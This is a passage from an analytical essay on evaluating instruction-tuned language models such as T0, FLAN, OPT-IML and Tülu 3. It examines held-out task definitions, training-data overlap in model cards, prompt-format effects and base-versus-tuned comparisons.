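A sceptic can argue from such cases that a task counts as unseen only under a particular grouping, which the experimenter chooses. If every dataset is its own category, any new dataset is a new kind of task, but if "read a text and pick an answer" is one category, very little in these collections is new. The grouping can therefore change the label while the model, the tuning data and the test stay the same.

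The sceptic is right about the label, but the measurements can still be useful. Let $N$ be the set of datasets that a developer withholds as relatives of the test, and $G(N)$ the gain from tuning on everything else. If related data can only help, withholding more of it can only reduce the gain:

$$N_1 \subseteq N_2 \;\Rightarrow\; G(N_2) \le G(N_1)$$

Suppose that tuning adds 20 points on entailment when the developer withholds only entailment data, and 14 when the developer also withholds paraphrase data. People who disagree about whether the two tasks are related can still agree that tuning adds at least 14 points without data from either. Withholding a broader group of tasks gives a lower bound on the gain for any narrower group within it.

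The bound depends on the assumption that related data never hurts, but the paraphrase experiment that T0's developers cite is a counterexample. Withholding more data also leaves fewer tuning tasks, which can lower the score regardless of similarity. To separate the two effects, a developer could withhold an equal number of unrelated tasks and see how much of the six-point difference remains.

Grouping tasks by form and grouping them by content also produce clusters that only partly overlap, so neither grouping is stricter than the other. To satisfy both, a developer has to withhold every task that either grouping counts as related to the test task. Wei and colleagues partly do this by letting a dataset belong to several clusters. When they test reading comprehension that needs commonsense, they also withhold ordinary reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

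A rule that excludes datasets related to a held-out task will miss any whose relationship to the task nobody has noticed. ReCoRD is a question-answering dataset, but all its questions amount to working out what an expression refers to, which is coreference resolution. T0's developers left it out of the tuning data because it belongs to SuperGLUE, a benchmark they had set aside. They say it would be impractical to search every question-answering dataset for hidden entailment or coreference questions.

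Evaluators can also use tests written to be unlike existing tasks. T0's developers did this with 14 tasks from BIG-bench. T0 beat T5+LM on all 14, and the average score rose from 36.0 to 46.6, but scores on seven rose by four points or less. On RTE, by comparison, the median rose by 29 points. The smaller gains on BIG-bench could mean that tuning carries over less to unfamiliar tasks, or that these tasks are harder for a model of this size.

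### Later releases of the same model

Developers often follow a research model with a version tuned on more data, including the datasets they had withheld. The later version is usually more useful but less suitable for testing whether instruction tuning improves performance on new tasks.

| Release | Tuning data | Kinds of task still fully held out |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 39 datasets | Entailment, coreference, sentence completion, word sense disambiguation, BIG-bench tasks |
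| T0+ | 49: adds datasets used to evaluate GPT-3, including HellaSwag | Entailment, coreference, word sense disambiguation, BIG-bench tasks |
| T0++ | 55: adds COPA, WSC, WiC and three more SuperGLUE datasets | Entailment, BIG-bench tasks |
| OPT-IML | 1,545 tasks | Several categories, including entailment, coreference and word analogy |
| OPT-IML-Max | All 1,991 tasks | None in the collection |

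Iyer and colleagues built OPT-IML-Max to compare OPT with Google models tuned on a similar number of tasks. RTE is a cross-task test for OPT-IML, but at best a supervised test for OPT-IML-Max. They also evaluated OPT-IML-Max on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and RAFT. How new these benchmarks are to the model depends on what the eight source collections contain.

The T0 family shows how much a change of setting can alter a score. These are median accuracies across prompts:

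| Dataset | T5+LM | T0 | T0+ | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 27.7 | 33.7 (cross-task) | 85.8 (supervised) | 85.7 (supervised) |
| COPA | 55.0 | 90.8 (cross-task) | 93.9 (cross-dataset) | 93.8 (supervised) |
| WiC | 50.2 | 57.2 (cross-task) | 55.5 (cross-task) | 70.0 (supervised) |
| RTE | 51.8 | 81.2 (cross-task) | 65.0 (cross-task) | 84.8 (cross-task) |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a short text. T0, which was not tuned on any sentence-completion tasks, scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. T0+ has the same architecture, size and training settings, but its tuning data includes HellaSwag's training examples, and it scores 52 points higher. On the BIG-bench tasks, which are new to both models, its average is only about three points higher. The HellaSwag result therefore shows that T0+ learned HellaSwag, but is no evidence that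 it became much better at new tasks.

Part of T0's low score comes from the prompts. When its developers removed the instructions and presented HellaSwag as plain text to continue, the median rose to 57.9%, which still leaves a gap of 28 points.

COPA appears in all three settings, but its score hardly changes. T0 already got nine out of ten right, so more training could add little, and a change of setting doesn't always inflate a result. RTE stays in the cross-task setting throughout, but its score still moves by up to 20 points, and adding datasets can also lower a score. The paper's text describes the entailment medians as rising at each step, but its full results show falls on RTE and two other entailment datasets between T0 and T0+.

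The model cards make it easy to confuse these versions. BigScience, the research project behind T0, recommends T0++ on that model's card because it performs best on average. The card then lists nine datasets as the "held-out tasks" for the whole family, but four of them (HellaSwag, COPA, WSC and WiC) also appear in its list of T0++ training data. Winogrande and Story Cloze are cross-dataset tests for T0++, so only the three entailment datasets are cross-task tests. Comparing task categories would miss the HellaSwag overlap, because the card lists that dataset under multiple-choice question answering for training and under sentence completion for evaluation.

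An outside evaluator who follows the card could therefore download the recommended model, run the listed tests and report zero-shot performance on unseen tasks. The T0 paper splits ANLI into three parts, so the nine datasets give eleven scores. The averages of the paper's median scores are 72.0 for T0++ and 62.5 for T0. About 70% of that 9.5-point difference comes from the four datasets in T0++'s tuning data. On the five entailment scores, T0++ leads by 4.6 points, about half as much.

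The project's code repository has a clearer warning. Its instructions, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, recommend T0++ for general use but describe T0 and T0+ as "intended for zero-shot evaluations on held-out tasks". Anyone evaluating T0+ still has to know to leave out HellaSwag.

OPT-IML's model cards give less information for checking whether a task was held out. According to Meta's card for the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML, this version was trained without several tasks that OPT-IML-Max was trained on. The card doesn't name those tasks, and its training data section describes the full collection of 2,000 tasks without separating the two versions. The OPT-IML-Max card by Iyer and colleagues has the same wording, so anyone choosing a test for either model needs the paper's list of splits.

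Researchers who know these models well also mix held-out and trained-on settings. The T0 paper reports that T0++ outperforms FLAN on COPA, but T0++ was trained on COPA's training examples, while the FLAN model tested on COPA was tuned without commonsense reasoning data. The OPT-IML paper's overview of its experiments names T0++ as the comparison on PromptSource, but its results table uses a version of T0 whose withheld categories match OPT-IML's. That version is the right choice, because with T0++ the WSC and WiC columns would have compared a model trained on the dataset with one that wasn't.

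### Choices made with the test in view

Tuning a model involves decisions such as how to mix the data, when to stop and which prompt to use. If developers base these decisions on scores from a held-out task, information about that task reaches the model or its evaluation even if none of its examples enter the tuning data.

When developers choose the recipe that scores best on the withheld tasks, some of the gain in score is luck. Suppose ten recipes are equally good, and each one's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and that advantage will vanish on other tasks. When recipes differ in quality, the rest of the gain is real improvement, but only on the withheld tasks and others like them.

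T0's developers avoided both kinds of effect in their main results. They chose the checkpoint without using the withheld tasks, and they did not select among prompts. For each test dataset, they report the median and interquartile range over all available prompts. They cite Perez and colleagues (2021), who argued that choosing the prompt with the best performance on labelled examples leaks information about the task, so the result is no longer truly zero-shot.

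Wei and colleagues report two scores for each dataset. One is the mean over all their prompt templates, of which there are up to ten, and estimates what a user would get with a typical instruction. The other is the score of the template that did best on a labelled development set, where one was available. The paper's best-known result, that FLAN beats GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, uses the second score.

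Choosing the template on development examples and scoring it on test examples gives a fair estimate of how well FLAN does with that template, but the choice requires labelled examples of a task that is supposed to be new. Wei and colleagues justify reporting this score by pointing out that a development set is sometimes available for choosing prompts by hand. T0's developers suspect that GPT-3's published scores also came from prompts tuned in this way. If so, comparing this FLAN score with GPT-3's treats both models alike. The comparison supports a claim about models with well-chosen prompts, but the mean over templates is better evidence of how FLAN handles an instruction for a new task.

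OPT-IML's developers used validation tasks, some from withheld categories, to choose the whole tuning recipe. Their comparison of ten data mixtures shows how much these choices could affect scores. When each collection's share was set by its size, Super-NaturalInstructions supplied 71% of tuning examples and FLAN supplied 5%. In the mixture they chose, Super-NaturalInstructions supplied 25%, FLAN 20% and PromptSource 45%. Compared with the size-based mixture, the chosen one raised the zero-shot score on withheld-category tasks in FLAN's format from 79.2 to 88.8, but lowered the five-shot score on reasoning datasets from 23.4 to 13.1. A developer more interested in reasoning could reasonably have chosen a different mixture.

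Results on withheld categories also influenced what Iyer and colleagues left out. Adding 0.5% of dialogue data lowered the zero-shot score from 58.9 to 51.9 on stereotype detection and from 17.2 to 10.4 on word analogy, two categories that were supposed to represent new kinds of task. The researchers read the model's outputs, found that it did not produce the required answer format, and dropped the dialogue data. They rejected a method of tuning with solved examples in the prompt for similar reasons, after it reduced five-shot performance on the same two categories.

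This is a sensible way to build a model, but stereotype detection and word analogy no longer provide independent evidence about new tasks once they have shaped the recipe. The final entailment tests are much better evidence because entailment was not a validation category. Choosing recipes on some withheld categories and testing on others is sound as long as the developers keep the two groups apart. A recipe that favours short, correctly formatted answers could still help on entailment, whose answers are also short and have a fixed format.

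### Tests the developers did not look at

Later developers applied this separation to whole benchmarks. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Besides instruction tuning, the models were trained on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. They divided their benchmarks into a development suite, which guided their decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not examine while developing the models.

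| Skill | Development tests, with the 8-billion-parameter model's scores | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU 68.2, PopQA 29.1, TruthfulQA 55.0 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard 69.0, DROP 62.6 | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH 43.7, GSM8K 87.6 | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval 83.9, HumanEval+ 79.2 | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval 82.4, AlpacaEval 2 34.5 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
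| Safety | Average of six tests 85.5 | None |

"Unseen" here means that the developers didn't look at the test, though the training data may still have included mathematics or coding. A lower score on an unseen test doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the test may be harder, as MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU. Comparing recipes is more informative. If one recipe beats another by five points on the development tests but scores the same on the unseen ones, the developers have probably fitted their choice to the development tests.

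The distinction matters most to the claim behind instruction tuning when the task is instruction following. IFEval adds constraints to a request, such as a minimum number of words, and uses a short program to check whether the answer obeys them. It has only 25 types of constraint. The training data that Lambert and colleagues released includes a reinforcement learning set named after IFEval, and other developers have built training data from IFEval's list of constraints. By mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it.

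Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether this skill extended to constraints that developers hadn't trained for. The team included several of Tülu 3's developers. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, attached to 300 user requests that had not been released. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at different stages were:

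| Version | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Preference-trained version, with further training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap alone is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, which could also lower scores. Tülu 3 gained 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench between instruction tuning and release, so most of the improvement carried over to IFBench even though its scores on the two benchmarks are more than 50 points apart.

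Their controlled experiments are more convincing, because the test stays the same and only the training changes. In one, they trained a model on the same constraints as the test but with different numbers. For example, training prompts set a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences, and test prompts set a maximum of 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked about as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

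They also removed whole categories of constraint from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while removing letter-case or format constraints made little difference. The loss therefore depends on which category is withheld, and an average over a few categories can hide this.

The last row of the IFBench table is evidence that training on some constraints can help with others. The model was trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of them in IFBench, and its IFBench score rose by 19 points. But the same researchers wrote the new training constraints and the test constraints, and they designed the training ones to cover skills that models lacked, including copying, counting and formatting, all of which IFBench tests. Because the test constraints are new examples of kinds the model trained on, the result is closer to a cross-dataset gain than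 a cross-task one.

The improvement was also narrow. On AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to general requests, the same training lowered the score from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers with the constraints removed from the prompts, it favored those the model gave before this training. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the trained model tended to prioritize the constraint over the request. In one example, the prompt contained a flower shop's pricing problem and a list of required words, and the model repeated the words over and over instead of solving the problem.

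IFBench is now public, so developers can use its scores to guide development, as they did with IFEval's. *LIFT* (2026) still describes IFBench's held-out constraints as a counter to overfitting on IFEval. For a model released after mid-2025, those constraints are held out only if its developers did not use IFBench while building it.

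## How much of the gain depends on prompts, scoring and solved examples

Even when a task stays out of tuning, the size of the gain on it depends on how testers put the questions and mark the answers. Iyer and colleagues compared OPT with OPT-IML on several collections of prompts. These are averages for the 175-billion-parameter models, with the base model's score first:

| Prompts | Coverage | No solved examples | With solved examples |
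|---|---|---|---|
| OPT's own | 14 standard datasets | 61.4 → 68.2 | 69.9 → 70.3 (32 examples) |
| PromptSource | 12 scores | 46.5 → 53.2 | 48.8 → 55.6 (5 examples) |
| FLAN | 15 scores | 40.6 → 65.7 | 45.8 → 65.6 (5 examples) |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 44 tasks in three withheld categories | 33.3 → 51.5 | 45.2 → 53.0 (5 examples) |

The scores in the first three rows are almost all accuracy, and those in the last row are Rouge-L. The same tuning run added 25 points by one of these measures and 0.4 by another.

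OPT's own prompts favor the base model most. OPT has one prompt per dataset, adapted from GPT-3's, and Iyer and colleagues note that these had already gone through prompt engineering. FLAN and PromptSource mostly have several templates per dataset, and their average scores include the bad templates.

With OPT's prompts and no solved examples, four datasets (RTE, CB, WSC and BoolQ) accounted for 85% of the total gain. Scores on the other ten rose by 1.4 points on average. Adding 32 solved examples raised the base model's average by about 8 points and the tuned model's by only 2, which nearly closed the gap. OPT-IML's tuning prompts left out solved examples, so the tuned model had little training in using them.

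The tuned and untuned models nearly tie on average, but their scores differ widely on some datasets. With 32 examples, tuning still raised the RTE score by 12.8 points (71.0 to 83.8), but it lowered the CB score by 16.4 (70.0 to 53.6), or about nine of its 56 items. Leaving CB out would raise the average gain from 0.4 to 1.7 points.

### StoryCloze with two kinds of prompt

StoryCloze gives a short story and two possible endings, so guessing gets half the items right. With OPT's prompt, tuning changed the 30-billion-parameter model's zero-shot accuracy from 80.3 to 80.1. With PromptSource's prompts, accuracy rose from 55.5 to 90.7. Both models contributed to the difference. Let $B$ and $T$ be the base and tuned scores, $p$ OPT's prompt and $q$ the PromptSource prompts. The gain is $G = T - B$ under either, and

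$$G_q - G_p = (T_q - T_p) + (B_p - B_q) = 10.6 + 24.8 = 35.4$$

About 70% of the difference comes from the base model doing worse with the new prompts. It picked the right ending four times in five when the test was written as ordinary text to continue, so its score of 55.5 is a poor measure of how well it can tell good endings from bad ones.

The remaining 30% is harder to dismiss, because the tuned model's 90.7 is higher than any score the base model reached, including its 84.1 with 32 solved examples. The prompts may have helped the tuned model. When a model scores each ending as a plain continuation, its input never contains both endings. A prompt that lists both, like the PromptSource version of COPA, allows a comparison, but perhaps only the tuned model could use it.

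Other datasets appear in more than one collection too. These are zero-shot scores at 175 billion parameters:

| Dataset | OPT's prompts | PromptSource | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 60.3 → 84.8 | 54.0 → 73.4 | 53.8 → 80.9 |
| CB | 46.4 → 69.6 | 38.9 → 56.4 | 8.9 → 75.4 |
| Winogrande | 73.7 → 73.0 | 50.1 → 56.6 | 57.7 → 62.4 |
| StoryCloze | 82.9 → 83.3 | 57.0 → 95.0 | |
| BoolQ | 60.1 → 71.4 | | 62.1 → 80.7 |
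| OpenBookQA | 58.4 → 58.2 | | 50.8 → 79.9 |
| ARC, easy | 67.0 → 70.8 | | 39.4 → 80.5 |
| ARC, challenge | 44.1 → 50.9 | | 31.0 → 61.2 |

RTE scores improve by 19 to 27 points regardless of the prompt, which makes this the most convincing cross-task result in the table. Scores on Winogrande, a coreference test, improve only with prompts that lower the base model's score by 16 points or more.

A fairer comparison might give each model the format that suits it best. If we take each model's highest score on each of these eight datasets, with or without solved examples, the tuned model leads by 8.4 points on average. It leads by 13.8 points on RTE and 15.4 on OpenBookQA, while the base model leads by 3.2 on Winogrande. Picking the best of several test scores inflates both models' results a little, and CB is small enough for this to matter. Still, a good part of the gain remains when the base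 model gets favourable prompts.

The choice of prompts for the base model also explains some of the difference between papers. On the same 15 scores, FLAN improved on LaMDA-PT by 9.8 points, while OPT-IML improved on OPT by 25.1. The two tuned models are only 3.4 points apart, but LaMDA-PT scored 11.9 points above OPT. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with the GPT-3 prompts, whereas OPT was tested with FLAN's instructions. On the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, LaMDA-PT scored 76.4 and OPT 39.4. OPT scored 67.0 with its own prompts, so most of that gap is probably due to format. LaMDA-PT also had far more pretraining text, which would account for some of the rest.

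### Comparing cross-dataset and cross-task gains

For OPT-IML, the FLAN collection includes both cross-dataset tests and cross-task tests, in which the whole task category is new. BoolQ, OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC are cross-dataset. Their zero-shot gains at 175 billion parameters are 18.6, 29.1, 41.1 and 30.2 points, a mean of 29.8. The other 11 scores, for entailment and coreference, are cross-task, and their mean gain is 23.5 points. The difference between these means may not show how much a gain shrinks when the category is new, because the two groups also test different tasks.

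The six-point difference does not isolate the effect of category practice, because the two groups contain different datasets, with different numbers of options and different room for improvement. The cross-task group covers only two categories, and three of its scores come from ANLI, which was built to be hard for models. The cross-task mean also depends heavily on CB, where the gain is 66.5 points. Without CB, the mean falls to 19.2.

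Changing the prompts alters the comparison even more. With OPT's own prompts, the mean gain on the same four cross-dataset tests is 5.4 points instead of 29.8. Three cross-task datasets (RTE, CB and Winogrande) appear in both collections, and they gain 15.7 points on average with OPT's prompts, so the cross-task gain is now larger than the cross-dataset gain. Part of this reversal comes from which datasets the collections share, because with FLAN's prompts those three already gained 32.8 points, more than the 29.8 on the cross-dataset tests. A cleaner design would keep the test and the prompts fixed and tune two models, one with related datasets and one without.

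### When the answer has the wrong form

CB has three possible labels, so random guessing would get about a third of the items right. With FLAN's prompts, the 30- and 175-billion-parameter OPT models both scored 8.9%, or five items out of 56. Their scores also matched each other on six other three-way entailment tests. Each score is an average over several templates, so two models whose answers depended on the items would be unlikely to match on all seven tests. Most likely, both models gave the same label to every item, and that label is correct for only five items in CB.

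Rank classification can produce a score far below chance, as an invented example shows. Suppose the options are "yes", "no" and "maybe". When the hypothesis follows from the premise, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05. When the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it gives 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The model separates the two cases, but "maybe" always wins, so both items count as wrong. If testers divided each probability by the option's average (0.02, 0.02 and 0.05), the model would get both right. A score far below chance is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the format, and only weak evidence that the model can't recognise entailment.

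Repeating one answer can also raise the base model's score. CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentences about stereotypes, which Iyer and colleagues turned into yes/no questions. OPT scored 85.5 on it at both sizes, and OPT-IML 175B scored 34.4. The identical OPT scores suggest that the model again repeated one answer, which was usually correct here. Including this one dataset lowers the average zero-shot gain on the PromptSource collection from 11.9 points to 6.7.

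Generated answers can fail more dramatically. On the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, the models had to write their answers and earned a Rouge-L score:

| Model | No solved examples | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 32.3 | 2.0 | 44.8 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 47.9 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| OPT 175B | 33.3 | 7.7 | 45.2 |
| OPT-IML 175B | 51.5 | 53.6 | 53.0 |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | 46.1 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

The model shows the ability with no solved examples and again with five, so two examples can't have removed it. Iyer and colleagues don't diagnose the collapse, but Rouge-L scores fall sharply when a model fails to stop. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "yes" followed by 99 other words, recall is 1 and precision is 0.01, so F1 is 0.02, or 2.0 on this scale. At 30 billion parameters, tuning would appear to add 45 points in a test with two examples but only 2 points in a test with five.

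Tuning can also make a model depend on a particular prompt format. Wang and colleagues trained this version of Tk-Instruct on prompts with two solved examples, and it does best with exactly two. It beats OPT-IML 175B by 11.7 points with two examples but loses to it by 5.4 points with none.

Three tasks with structured data show how differently solved examples can affect the gain. The scores are Rouge-L at 30 billion parameters:

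| Dataset | What the model has to write | No solved examples | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (supervised) | A database query | 19.2 → 84.3 | 43.2 → 81.3 |
| DART (withheld) | Sentences that express given facts | 14.4 → 43.0 | 40.6 → 44.3 |
| MultiWoZ (withheld) | A record of what a customer has asked for | 1.6 → 3.2 | 87.6 → 40.0 |

Spider has the largest gain, as expected for a supervised test. Five examples more than double the base model's score but still leave it 38 points below the tuned model's, so tuning probably taught the model something about the task that five examples could not. On DART, five examples raise the base model's score nearly as much as tuning did, which suggests that the base model mainly lacked the expected answer format.

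On MultiWoZ, by contrast, instruction tuning lowers the five-example score. Neither model can produce the notation for the customer's requests without seeing it, but the base model learns it from five examples much better than the tuned model does. At 175 billion parameters the drop is smaller, from 79.9 for the base model to 59.0 for the tuned one. A plausible explanation is that tuning on direct answers to instructions weakened the model's tendency to continue a pattern, which this test relies on, but the OPT-IML paper doesn't test this.

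### Instructions or just practice

A gain on a held-out task could come from training on many tasks rather than from the instructions. Wei and colleagues tested this by tuning LaMDA-PT on the same tasks without the instructions. In one version, each training example contained only an input and its answer, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. In another, each input began with a label naming the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They tested every version on four held-out task clusters.

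The first row below is an average of the base model's published scores on the same datasets, calculated in the same way:

| Tuning | Test prompt | Average over four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3's prompts | 38.5 |
| Inputs and answers only | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset names | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset names | Task and dataset names | 47.0 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |

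Training on many tasks without identifying them produced no improvement over the base model prompted in its own format. The comparison was unfair to the trained model, however, because its test prompts contained instructions and its training examples did not. The instructions were needed in the test to specify the task.

The version with names is a better control because the model could be tested in the same format it was trained on. It scored 8.5 points above the base model and 8.2 below full FLAN. So about half of the gain in this experiment required only a label that distinguished the tasks, and the other half came with written instructions. The labels contain words like "translation" and "French", though, so this version doesn't isolate the effect of training on the tasks without any verbal description of them.

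The result varies by cluster. On entailment, the version with dataset names beat the one with instructions by 4.0 points (60.2 to 56.2). CB, one of the five scores in that average, accounts for the lead, because the version with names scored 83.9 on it and FLAN averaged 64.1 over its templates. Instructions led names by 15.8 points on closed-book questions and by 12.5 on reading comprehension. These two clusters are much better evidence that a model learns to use the wording of an instruction.

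Instruction tuning helps less when the task is already to complete a piece of text. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant for these tasks because they are close to what the base model learned in pretraining. This fits the finding that OPT-IML did not improve on Winogrande with OPT's prompts.

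### Newer models with solved examples

The OPT and FLAN comparisons date from 2021 and 2022. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 more recent pairs, from 1 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, on 21 datasets. Every prompt included one to 20 solved examples, mostly in a plain question-and-answer layout. When a dataset had several prompts or scoring methods, the paper used each model's best result.

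Under these conditions, the base model scored higher in nine pairs and the tuned model in the other nine. The base models averaged 0.3 points higher. For Llama 2 70B, the base model led 64.8 to 60.9, while for Llama 3.2 3B the tuned model led 55.6 to 53.6. The tuned models had usually had preference training too, so the comparison reflects the combined effect of everything developers did after pretraining.

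They also built models in between the two. If $W_B$ and $W_I$ are the parameters of the base and tuned models, then

$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

gives the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. This needs no further training. They tried steps of one eighth, and for every pair the best score came at some $\lambda$ below 1. For Llama 3 8B, the halfway model scored 61.9, compared with 59.4 for the base model and 58.3 for the tuned one.

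İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine values on the same benchmark they report, so improvements of a point or less may be partly luck. The general pattern is more reliable because it recurs across 18 pairs. For the 17 pairs whose best version was a mixture, that version did worse than the fully tuned model on AlpacaEval 2's general requests, with a win rate against a version of GPT-4 that was 0.9 to 16.6 points lower. Full tuning therefore helped with open requests but slightly hurt performance on short, structured answers.

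### Unequal attempts at mathematics

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report much larger leads for base models. They tested eight pairs, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MedCalc consists of clinical calculations. Base scores again come first:

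| Model | GSM8K, no solved examples | GSM8K, eight | MedCalc, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | 83.3 → 85.8 | 42.7 → 30.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | 96.2 → 97.4 | 70.1 → 60.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | 95.4 → 91.5 | 51.7 → 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | 97.1 → 95.8 | 63.0 → 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 95.8 | 76.2 → 70.1 |

The base and tuned models generated their attempts differently. The base models used CoT decoding, which starts one attempt from each of the 20 most likely first tokens and then takes the most likely token at every later step. A small helper model extracted the answer from each base-model output. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, and were sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05.

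That temperature makes the samples nearly identical. It raises each token's probability to the power of 20 before rescaling, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model picks the second about once in 3,300 times. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 98.8% of the time, compared with 20% for 20 identical attempts. Varied samples may help especially on MedCalc, because many clinical risk scores are small whole numbers that a model can guess. The base models led in every pair on the risk and diagnosis categories.

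The zero-shot GSM8K scores also look more like a format failure than a loss of mathematical skill. The tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 84.8, while the one with a trillion scored 67.6. Eight solved examples raised the larger model's score to 95.8. These results support the conclusion by Munjal and colleagues that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns, but not the stronger claim that the base models reason better. The researchers leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

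Some of the MedCalc results also need checking. Two different 3-billion-parameter base models have the same score in six of seven categories. The zero-shot scores for the base Qwen3-8B also match the one-shot scores for the base Qwen3-0.6B in every category. These matches may be copying errors, and the base models' largest leads are in the two 3-billion-parameter pairs.

On Math-500, a harder set of problems, the gap between the base and tuned models depended on the automatic grader. The base Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with a standard grader, but by only 0.8 with another, Math-Verify. The tuned Kimi-K2 was 0.4 points ahead of its base model with the first grader and 0.4 behind with the second. Both graders rejected "C" when the reference answer was the same letter in brackets.

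The study also includes Math-Perturb Hard, 279 problems altered so that a familiar method of solution no longer works. The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 94.2 on Math-500 but 76.3 on the altered problems, and Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8 to 22.2. Munjal and colleagues take such drops as signs of limited generalisation. But they report results on the altered problems only for tuned models, so we can't tell whether tuning made the drop larger. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points with the standard grader and 16 with Math-Verify.

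### Small models and tests without instructions

Some tests give a model no instructions at all. Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *UrBLiMP*, built 5,696 pairs of Urdu sentences that differ in one point of grammar, much like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" in English. For each sentence $x$ of $T$ tokens, they computed the *perplexity*

$$\text{ppl}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

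which is lower when the model finds the text more probable. A model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the base version won at every size:

| Parameters | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.7 | 71.5 | −15.2 |
| 4 billion | 88.1 | 78.9 | −9.2 |
| 12 billion | 92.7 | 85.9 | −6.8 |
| 27 billion | 92.4 | 86.8 | −5.6 |

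The difference was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. Adeeba and colleagues suggest that tuning may harm smaller models' grasp of syntax. However, the test strongly favours the base models, because they were trained to predict ordinary text. A tuned model has learned to answer in a conversation, so a bare sentence is an unusual input for it, as an instruction is for a base model. Asking the tuned models which sentence is correct would show whether they had lost the grammar or only changed the probabilities they give to plain text.

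On other tests, small models appear to gain the most from tuning. On Math-500 with the standard grader, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 29.0 to 67.2, a gain of 38 points, while the 70-billion-parameter one gained 7. But a small model's gain can shrink or disappear when the prompt includes solved examples, as it did with OPT-IML-Max, the version tuned on the whole collection. At 1.3 billion parameters, tuning raised the zero-shot score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 23.5, slightly below chance, to 34.9. With five examples, the score rose only from 25.9 to 29.5. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the model had to write exact answers after three examples, its score fell from 27.9 to 26.5.

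Prompt format may also help explain why tuning hurt small models in FLAN's tests but not in T0's. Wei and colleagues generally tested their untuned model with GPT-3's prompts, while T0's developers gave both models the same instructions. A base model that can't handle its prompts scores lower, which leaves room for a larger gain from tuning. Separating this effect from the other differences between the experiments would require testing the same small pair of models under both prompting setups.

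### Is usability an ability?

These results may mean that tuning mostly reveals what the base model could already do. OPT's near-tie with OPT-IML after 32 solved examples supports this, as do the similar scores that İrsoy and colleagues found in newer pairs of base and tuned models. It also fits that OPT-IML's tuning was brief. If so, a base model's score of 39.4 on easy science questions understates its ability, and the 67.0 from a better prompt is a more accurate measure.

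The evidence for this reading is incomplete, though. Solved examples can teach a model something about the task, so a base model that catches up with 32 of them may not have had the ability beforehand. The base model also does not always catch up. The RTE gain remains with every set of prompts and with 32 solved examples, and the base model with FLAN's prompts is still 20 points behind when given five. Giving both models the same training on the task before the test would be a stronger check than adding examples to the prompt.

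A defender of the larger gains can reply that the ability to work without careful prompting is what matters. Someone with a new task seldom has labelled examples for comparing ten prompts, so if a plain request fails, it doesn't help them that an engineered prompt would have worked. Iyer and colleagues argue along these lines when they suggest that tuning improves robustness and reduces the need for prompt engineering. On this view, the whole rise from 55.5 to 90.7 on StoryCloze is a real improvement, even though the base model scores 80.3 with a better prompt.

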